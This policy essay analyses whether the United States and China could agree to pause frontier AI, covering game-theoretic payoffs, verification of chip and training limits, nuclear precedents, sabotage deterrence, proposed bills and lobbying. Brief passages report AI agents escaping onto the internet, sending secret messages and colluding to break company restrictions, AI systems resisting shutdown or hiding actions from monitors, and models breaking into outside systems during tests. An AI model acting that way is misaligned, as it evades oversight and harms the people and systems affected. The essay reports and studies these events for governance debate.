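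In the model, a large lead makes it easier for the United States to pause but gives China more reason to refuse. This is some reason to doubt Anthropic's view that safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large advantage. China might still agree if it feared that the United States would otherwise use its lead to dominate China, but the model doesn't include that kind of bargaining.

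Roussel and colleagues think a stable pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite the 2023 letter, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are good evidence of wider concern, but they don't show that leaders now fear losing control more than losing the race.

### Uncertain payoffs and leaders who deny the risk

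All these results depend on payoffs that nobody can measure. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, doubts that the United States could gain a decisive strategic advantage over China soon enough to justify racing for one. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to impose the governments it wanted, and its advantage over China is much smaller. A race might therefore end in a dangerous standoff between two better-armed countries.

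Overestimating the prize has the same effect as wanting it too much. In the invented example, a government that believed D was 1.2 would break a pause in the hope of getting 1.08. If the true value were 1.05, it would get about 0.95, less than it had before. A government can also underestimate the prize, and even one that judges it correctly must allow for a rival that misjudges it.

Mistakes about the danger can matter even more, and Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A leader who sees no risk of extinction will race whenever D is above 1 and domination is worse than leading, however dangerous the race really is. If the other country's leaders know this, they may race too, even though they believe in the danger. A trust dilemma therefore requires each government to take the risk seriously and believe that the other does too. Abraham and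 colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries see the same benefits and risks.

Outsiders can't easily tell a government that badly wants dominance from one that doesn't believe in the danger. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" fits either description. The difference matters to anyone trying to change the policy, because better evidence of the danger could persuade a sceptic to accept a pause but might not persuade someone who already accepts the danger and thinks dominance is worth the risk.

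### Companies, elections and changing risks

Treating each country as a single player also hides the competition within it, such as the race between American companies. Roussel and colleagues point out that politicians also compete. A president who faces an election within four years may prefer a policy with quick benefits over one that would serve the country better in the long run.

Companies in a prisoner's dilemma are unlikely to pause voluntarily. But that is a poor reason for a government to reject a pause, because a law could bind all of its own companies at once, though not a foreign rival.

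The game could also change during a pause. Roussel and colleagues expect that a country might hold back only until further safety work is worth less to it than getting ahead. Suppose a government with D at 1.1 is keeping a pause because racing alone carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. If researchers use the time to cut that risk to 1 percent, racing alone becomes worth 1.09, and the government has a reason to break the pause. Making AI safer could thus turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, unless the two countries have agreed in advance how to resume development together.

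## Whether an agreement could remove the conflict

An American pause gives China the lead only if China continues development. If both countries stop, and each can check that the other has stopped, the United States is no more exposed to Chinese domination than it was before. It gives up only the chance to pull further ahead. A mutual pause could therefore largely remove the conflict between survival and freedom from domination, but a government that wants to be much stronger than China would still have to weigh that goal against survival.

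### What a freeze does to relative power

If a freeze began today, the United States would enter it with models about six months ahead of China's and roughly 16 times China's computing power. Stopping large training runs would not fully preserve the lead in models. Unless the agreement also restricted distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, Chinese companies could use small, permitted training runs to bring their models closer to existing American ones.

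The gap in computing power matters more if the agreement collapses, because both countries would then resume training and the one with more chips would move faster. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of about 13 months. If Chinese factories narrowed the advantage to fourfold during the pause, the lead would be only about six and a half months. Freezing chip production as well as training would keep the ratio where it is.

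The US advantage in chips would protect Washington against a Chinese withdrawal, because China would gain little by openly abandoning the deal. Beijing would see the same chips as a threat, since the United States could leave the deal and pull further ahead. Chinese negotiators would therefore have reason to ask for limits on how many chips each side may hold, which would weaken Washington's protection.

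Secret cheating is more dangerous than an open collapse, because the cheater advances while the other country stands still.

### How reliable verification must be

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification does not have to be perfect, because a country in a trust dilemma can tolerate some doubt about its rival.

The standard rises with the value a government places on dominance. In the invented example used earlier, a government that values sole leadership 20 percent more than mutual restraint expects 1.08 from racing alone, 1 from keeping the pause and 0.68 if both countries race. Suppose that inspectors catch cheating with probability p, early enough for the other country to race on equal terms. A cheater then expects

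1.08 − 0.40 × p,

which is less than 1 if p is above 0.2. If the government values leadership 50 percent more than restraint, p must be above about 0.64. If it values leadership twice as much, even certain detection leaves a cheater no worse off than if it had complied.

Better inspection may also let inspectors learn things that threaten the country they inspect. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider this the main reason arms control is rare. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that the problem is smallest when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and the technology is not integrated into the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would need enormous, conspicuous data centres that could be kept apart from the computers that run military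 AI. Their view is less plausible now than when they wrote in 2024, because companies now sell their frontier models to the public and use them to build the next ones.

### What inspectors would check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives inspectors three tasks: bring every new chip into a monitored data centre, stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, and find the chips that were already outside monitored data centres when the agreement began.

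New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits, three companies make the high-speed memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to its data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

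Inspectors at a monitored data centre would need to tell training from inference. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would limit the speed of connections between chips, since large training runs need chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Inspectors could also use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared computation to check the result. Chips that they could not check would have to be switched off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already supplements its visits with round-the-clock surveillance.

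A developer might also disguise a training run as something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests looking for implausible declarations, such as a big AI company's report that it used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

Hidden sites are the weakest point of an agreement. Satellites can spot a data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

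Electricity records can show a large load that stays constant day and night, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. A site that generated its own power would not appear in a utility's records.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tried to hide them. If someone did, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect they could trace all but about a million of the rest. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than these public estimates.

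How much a hidden site matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a secret site would reach these limits after the following times:

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
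|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

If dangerous systems need 10²⁷ operations, anyone violating the agreement would need a site large enough to have a good chance of being found, but if 10²⁴ is enough, they could use a building that looks like a supermarket.

As algorithms improve, the situation moves from the right of the table towards the left. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a system that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ after four years. 10,000 hidden chips could then train it in five weeks instead of eight years. Developers might also split a training run among many small sites.

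For this reason Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives decentralised training methods as an example of research that an agreement might ban for undermining verification. Research gives off no heat that satellites could detect, so inspectors would have to interview scientists, watch where leading researchers work, and protect whistleblowers, who would take great risks in an authoritarian state. A few people with a good idea could still evade all of these measures.

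Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding rogue data centres. They also warn that some verification methods will work only if work on them starts early, and that very capable AI might help a cheater defeat these methods. In the July 2026 version of their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues judge that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will does not exist.

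### The Baruch Plan and the missile treaty

Nuclear diplomacy offers one clear failure and one success. The failure was an American plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, with inspectors in every country, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs before agreeing on controls. Neither side changed its position, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

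Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the United States still had the only bombs and knew how to make more. If the agreement had then broken down, the United States could have rearmed long before anyone else. A freeze that left China with worse models and far fewer chips would put China in a similar position. But fairer terms might not have saved the plan, because Stalin badly wanted a bomb and already had a programme to build one.

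The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 worked for about three decades. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Each country stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories and inspected other sites at short notice. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

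The Soviet Union accepted much larger cuts than the United States because both sides would end at zero and because it wanted American missiles out of Europe. This shows that a country will give up a numerical advantage if the result makes it safer. The treaty is a weaker precedent for verification, because missiles are easy to count and have no civilian use, while the chips that could train a dangerous model also run commercial AI services.

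### Four designs for an agreement

Representative Greg Casar would pause American frontier development while negotiating an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China." Casar argues that domestic limits would show China that the United States is serious, MeriTalk reported. Brett Guthrie called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to expect China to respond in kind. Timing is the bigger problem, because negotiations on the missile treaty took six years and the US lead is about six months. Casar's plan would need either a quick interim freeze by both countries or a date on which the American pause would end if China had not joined.

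Under Amodei's plan, companies in democracies slow down before their governments seek limits with authoritarian states, although the steps need not happen strictly in order. A treaty could build on the access that the plan gives outside evaluators. The plan protects the United States if China refuses, but that protection also gives China less reason to agree.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, starts with a deal between two governments to regulate frontier AI together. They ban runaway intelligence explosions but do not immediately stop progress. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and expects that without such action superintelligence would arrive in 2030. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change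 the ending* (2026).

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, says that audited sites would hold 98.5 percent of chips. Verification would take one or two years to develop, and the plan assumes that no one could assemble a dangerous amount of untracked computing for about ten years. The other 1.5 percent of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips, enough for three large secret sites. But monitored chips would outnumber the hidden ones by about 65 to one, so the other countries could restart development and overtake the secret project if inspectors discovered it in time.

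The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) asks for much less in *Idea*. He proposes that the United States commit in advance to a one-month pause once a panel of experts confirms that AI has crossed a defined threshold. During that month, the United States would host a convention on how to govern an intelligence explosion. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The threshold would need to be early enough that no country was yet far more powerful than the rest and ordinary threats were still effective, but late enough for governments to see the danger.

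| Design | When the US slows or stops | What China is asked to do | Effect on the US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's pause and treaty | Immediately | Negotiate a treaty during the pause | Shrinks until China joins |
| Amodei's sequence | Together with other democracies | Accept limits later | Chip controls are meant to preserve it |
| Plan A | After a deal with China | Regulate jointly and open its data centres | Fades over time |
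| MacAskill's convention | For one month at a set threshold | Pause for the same month | Falls by a month at most |

MacAskill's convention would require the United States to give up the least, but a month is very little time to write rules that two rivals would trust, and nothing would oblige either to follow them afterwards. Plan A comes closest to solving the problem of a rival that keeps developing AI during a pause, but it also requires the most from both governments before the danger is obvious.

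### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer a way to restrain both countries without a treaty. They argue that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks on a training run and bombing the data centres if those failed. The prospect of sabotage would deter states from trying. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and want governments to make it more stable by spelling out how they would escalate and building data centres away from cities.

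If such threats are credible, the United States can't achieve lasting dominance through superintelligence, because China would stop it first. Washington would then lose very little by agreeing to a mutual pause.

The analogy with nuclear weapons is weak, though. Nuclear retaliation works even after the enemy has attacked, but sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, and there is no warning when a training run becomes dangerous. A government could therefore act too late to stop the project, or so early that it risks starting a war over an ordinary commercial model. Both mistakes are more likely because a rival's AI is hard to measure, as Rendall and colleagues stress. A rival may also have hidden data centres, which a government can't bomb until it finds them.

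Katzke and Futerman treated the incentive to attack as a reason to avoid a race. The threat of sabotage is more useful for enforcing a clear agreement than for replacing one, because under a treaty each side would at least know what counts as a violation.

### Whether parity is the price

In his first essay, Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Chinese commentators noticed, and on 16 September the Global Times published a response. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) argued that American companies asking for a slowdown and officials refusing one both wanted to contain China and preserve US technological hegemony. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman,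 had already answered the calls for a slowdown by warning that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm global governance.

Part of the charge is correct, since Amodei openly wants to protect the American lead. Ma's prediction has proved less accurate, because Anthropic has delayed its next main training run. The article also questions the motives of people who warn about loss of control but doesn't address whether they are right. Two months later, the Communist Party's own theory journal published a similar warning.

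President Trump makes the same accusation in reverse, that China wants a slowdown because it is losing. Each side suspects the other of wanting a pause to avoid defeat. A pause helps whichever country would otherwise have lost ground, so if both governments expect to gain from racing, both will refuse. They are more likely to agree if each fears it would do worse in the race, or if both fear losing control of the AI they build.

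Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an agreement could not easily remove the conflict. Plan A appeals to China by giving it access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, but he thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage, on the other hand, would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment".

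China might accept an agreement that leaves it somewhat behind the United States. If it expected chip controls and faster American research to widen the gap, it could be better off with a freeze that left it six months behind than with a race. But it is unlikely to accept permanent inferiority in a technology that it thinks could decide its survival. A long agreement would probably have to offer China parity in frontier AI, or at least a believable path to it.

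That is less than it sounds, because parity in models would not put the United States at China's mercy. Washington could also attach conditions to the chips, selling them only for use in jointly inspected data centres. Chinese businesses could run AI there while inspectors made sure that nobody used the chips for forbidden training. China would still benefit from the chips if it expelled the inspectors, so the deal would also need a way to disable the chips.

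### Where the talks stand

The two governments are discussing AI, but not a pause. They agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel at the September summit. The White House then promised another exchange by November, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interprets as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month.

Trump ruled out more ambitious cooperation. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the summit, according to CBS News. He put the lead at a year or more, about twice as long as most measurements suggest. Days earlier he had told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

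In November Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Shared tests would be useful groundwork for verification, but they would not limit what either country builds.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

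Bessent announced the most specific result afterwards, saying both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if both countries honour the understanding, it would restrict only the use of AI in war, not its development. Bessent said it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

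China is building institutions of its own. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, which did not include the United States, Britain or the European Union. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, saw no sign at the time that Beijing wanted to slow AI development.

Unofficial contacts have gone on longer. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019, and the two have published three reports on terminology. Negotiators may need that work to agree on what a treaty covers. The White House says Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence", which would make it awkward to draft a treaty that bans superintelligence but permits other AI.

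Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Chip controls remain in dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government has publicly offered the other a mutual pause.

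## How governments, companies and voters weigh the two

Because no mutual pause is on offer, American politicians mostly argue about what the United States should do by itself. They rarely say how much risk of extinction they would accept to stay ahead of China. Their policies give some idea, because the politicians behind each policy treat one of these dangers as obvious and ask for evidence of the other.

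### Which danger needs proof

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) assumes that falling behind is dangerous. Trump writes in the preamble that competitors are racing to exploit AI and that dominance is therefore "a national security imperative". The opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, add that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Neither passage estimates how likely a rival is to win or how bad that would be.

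The priorities of the White House's AI plan include safety work such as interpretability research, model evaluations and biosecurity, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies. Transformer reports that the plan also aims to remove regulatory barriers and discourage state AI laws. Companies keep building while the safety work goes on, so anyone who wants to slow development has to prove the danger first.

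*White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) says the plan treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security. On that view, a rule that slows American companies is a security risk. Scott Bessent has written that "the real threat to AI safety" is letting another country set the global standard.

Trump's remarks in September 2026 put the burden of proof on the same side. According to CBS News, he denied "downplaying" the risks and said the country could add guardrails, but complained about "negative voices" and predicted that AI would be "more good than bad". Supporters of a pause could accept that prediction and still want a pause, because an AI that cured diseases in 95 of 100 possible futures and killed everyone in the other five would usually do more good than harm.

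The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would shift the burden of proof to developers. According to a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, whether or not it had done harm. Developers of other advanced AI would have to stop until a new federal department had written safety rules. They would then need federal approval before deploying a system, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

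The sponsors think recent events justify this presumption of danger. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and how OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

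The bill's definitions affect how much of its lead the United States would lose. The first of the six characteristics is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors say that today's models can already automate it. If they are right, the bill would outlaw models that American companies already have, whereas most pause proposals would let the United States keep them.

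The definition of superintelligence has also changed. The early summary by Sanders and Casar covered systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the version the Associated Press described three weeks later covered systems that exceed human ability. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. Reason points out that the original bill never defines recursive self-improvement.

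ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs. This argument is not about dominance, because Americans would lose those benefits even if China stopped too.

A third approach is to intervene only after something goes wrong. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure, but only after finding that a "covered incident has occurred". An incident could be unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. It could also be an AI system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing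 a goal that its developer did not intend, even if nobody is hurt. A company that ignored an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

The bill has important gaps. It excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", which might include the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems. Officials could argue that an exercise accidentally connected to the internet was not a proper test, but the company could dispute that. The bill also appears to cover only technology that a company offers to outside customers, so it might not cover a dangerous model that the company used only internally unless officials widened the definitions. The listed emergency powers are for stopping systems that are already running, and none explicitly covers halting the training of a successor.

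These limits also mean that the United States would lose little or none of its lead under the bill, so someone who gives dominance great weight could vote for it. Moran said that AI will keep advancing "and it should", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). A supporter quoted by the office called the bill a "braking system that lets American AI accelerate".

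| Policy | Danger it presumes | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Action plan and Trump's statements | Falling behind a rival | That AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and systems that could lead to it | That other advanced AI meets federal safety rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act | That large AI systems may sometimes need stopping | That an incident has occurred, before any emergency order |

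### Chip sales as a test

If the US government put dominance above everything else, it would be unlikely to sell powerful AI chips to China, its main rival. The Biden administration restricted such sales in October 2022, partly because officials believed the first country to reach AGI would gain an irreversible advantage. The Trump administration has loosened the controls and allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China on certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

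David Sacks, then Trump's main AI adviser, argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. According to Transformer, his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had nearly disproved. If AGI is far off, a temporary lead in models matters less than winning customers. Nvidia, which profits from the sales, likewise says that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world.

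These reasons are consistent with seeking dominance as market share, but they are harder to reconcile with the fear that losing a few months of lead would be disastrous. By the rough rule used earlier, each doubling of the American advantage in computing power adds a little over three months to the lead. If chip sales gave China a quarter more computing power, the lead would shrink by about a month, as much as it would under William MacAskill's proposed one-month pause. Sacks has also said that "every month counts". A government willing to give up a month of lead to sell chips cannot consistently reject a short pause merely because it would shorten the lead by a month.

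Officials could answer that the sales will protect the lead in the long run by keeping China dependent on American chips. But Beijing has in effect blocked H200 imports to help its own chipmakers, so it apparently wants to avoid that dependence. This weakens the case for selling, though it also means the approvals have probably done the United States little harm so far. In November, Washington tightened a separate control on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

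US policy treats dominance as very important but not paramount, because officials give up some of it for exports and influence. It is harder to tell how they would weigh dominance against survival. Officials who doubt that AGI is near may not believe they face that choice.

### What companies ask for and what they could gain

A July 2026 letter from AI company employees, published with 1,134 signatures, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, which was easy because it did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

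Some employees went further and endorsed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The law would stop much of their employers' work, so self-interest probably doesn't explain their support, but they may not be typical of their colleagues.

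The companies have also promised to stop if they could not operate their technology safely. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Meta's pledge to "stop development", OpenAI's to "halt further development" and a similar one that Anthropic made in 2023. In September the sponsors complained that no company had taken meaningful steps to honour its pledge. Anthropic has since postponed its next main training run by at least six weeks. Even so, each company decides for itself whether its model has become too dangerous, and stopping could cost it billions of dollars.

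Sacks has accused AI companies of regulatory capture, shaping regulation to serve their own interests, usually at their competitors' expense. When their leaders called for a slowdown in September, he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", CBS News reported. The charge is plausible for some proposals. Tighter chip controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Congress is considering a waiver of antitrust law that would let leading companies coordinate on safety standards. The charge fits the AI Kill Switch Act less well, because the act would exempt smaller competitors. It applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.

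Sacks's advice also ignores that companies want a common rule because any company that slows down alone will lose business to the others. Transformer describes Sacks as an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI, all of which could gain from lighter regulation.

For years, companies have used the Chinese threat to win favours from Washington. Transformer's history draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper that the history's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave the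 United States behind China.

In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the 2025 action plan, including in arguments for relaxing copyright rules on training data. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman then launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

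Anthropic cites the threat to US dominance in arguing for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia's allies cite it in arguing for looser ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million defence deal, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". That year Wang also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that fear of falling behind a rival could lead officials to gamble with human survival.

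Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. This is a good reason to discount what companies say about China, but China could still be a threat. Critics of the race also have backers. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that is concerned with catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic.

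Talk of a race can also help cause one. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

### What voters would accept

Polls that ask voters whether AI is dangerous or developing too fast do not show how they would weigh survival against dominance. Someone might want slower development to protect jobs, or because of data centres. Fortune mentions a poll in which Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the past year. A voter with these concerns may never have thought about extinction, and might stop supporting slower development on hearing that China would take the lead.

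A better poll would state the downside of a pause and ask about unilateral and mutual pauses separately. Pollsters could ask one group whether the United States should pause the most advanced AI if China continued and might overtake it, and another group whether it should pause if inspectors could confirm that China had paused too. The difference between the answers would show how much of the opposition depends on China. Pollsters could also vary the length of the pause and the size of the risk, since a voter might accept a six-month pause but not a ten-year one.

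Even a clear answer might have little effect on how people vote. Surveys during the Cold War and since have found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most did not list it among their country's biggest problems, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Matthew Rendall's summary of his 2026 study of nuclear weapons. In 1986 Howard Schuman and colleagues suggested that people felt unable to do anything about nuclear war and saw it as a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment was a problem now.

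Some politicians are nonetheless betting that AI will matter to voters. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's Democratic Senate candidate, called in September for a pause on frontier AI research until it could be done safely. Possible presidential candidates, including Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, have published plans to regulate AI. The issue also crosses party lines. Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

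### Why national threats come first

Nathan Sears pointed out that no state can survive the end of humanity, and he asked why states repeatedly fail to act against threats to everyone. His theory builds on securitisation, in which leaders present something as a threat to survival so that people will accept extraordinary measures against it. Macrosecuritisation means doing this on behalf of all humanity. Sears concluded that its success depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or are rivals, according to the abstract of his dissertation in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, on the Effective Altruism Forum.

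No world government exists to act for humanity, so the task falls to the strongest states. Rival states tend to ask what a dangerous technology would do for their enemies, so a limit that would protect everyone looks like a concession. Trump's response to calls for an AI slowdown fits this pattern, since he suspects that China wants one because it is losing.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, note that no attempt to treat nuclear weapons or climate change in this way has yet succeeded. This makes the theory hard to test, because it is difficult to tell whether rivalry caused the failures. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find the existing explanations unconvincing and look instead at how people think about time, because an appeal to human survival requires an audience to accept that humanity's time could run out.

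Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* that the strategic thinking of rival great powers provided the justification for nuclear deterrence and obscured the case for protecting humanity as a whole.

Rendall builds on Sears but gives more weight to timing and to who bears the risk. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity. Many scientists and politicians wanted international control, but President Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had organised their defences around the weapons, and giving them up had become difficult. This illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how harmful it will be.

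Nuclear weapons also seem to make major war less frequent, but they risk a far worse disaster if deterrence fails. People alive now get most of the benefit, while other countries and future generations bear much of the risk. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, a president who served four years would face a risk of about 4 percent, but the risk over a century would be 63 percent. Each president can reasonably hope that the disaster will happen after their term.

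Rendall thinks AI could follow the same pattern if alignment is a continuing struggle or a solution doesn't last. Each new model would then bring large profits and only a small added risk, so there would always be a reason to build one more. Many people instead expect a single dangerous transition, after which a well-aligned superintelligence would keep everyone safe.

### Whether officials should wait for proof

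An official might reply that voters elected the government to protect Americans rather than humanity, and that it cannot shut down an industry over an unproven danger. The first point is weak because extinction would kill Americans too, including most of today's voters if it happened within a decade, as some researchers fear.

The demand for proof would be fair if officials applied it to both dangers. Chinese hacking and break-ins by AI systems are proven threats, but Chinese domination and extinction from AI are both still disputed predictions. A government that acts on the prediction about China has already accepted acting without proof.

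How much evidence officials need also depends on what they plan to do. Courts should demand strong evidence before sending someone to prison, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow sentences of up to 20 years, including for some reckless violations. Licensing requires less evidence of danger because the applicant has to prove safety, as drug companies must before they sell a medicine. The bill would create a similar rule for advanced AI below superintelligence, and Congress could adopt that part without the prison terms.

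Waiting for an incident, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, works if the first serious failure is small enough to survive and people can still switch the system off. It would not work for a sudden loss of control. Licensing could prevent one only if tests revealed the danger in advance, and Anthropic's tests did not predict how Claude Mythos 5 would behave.
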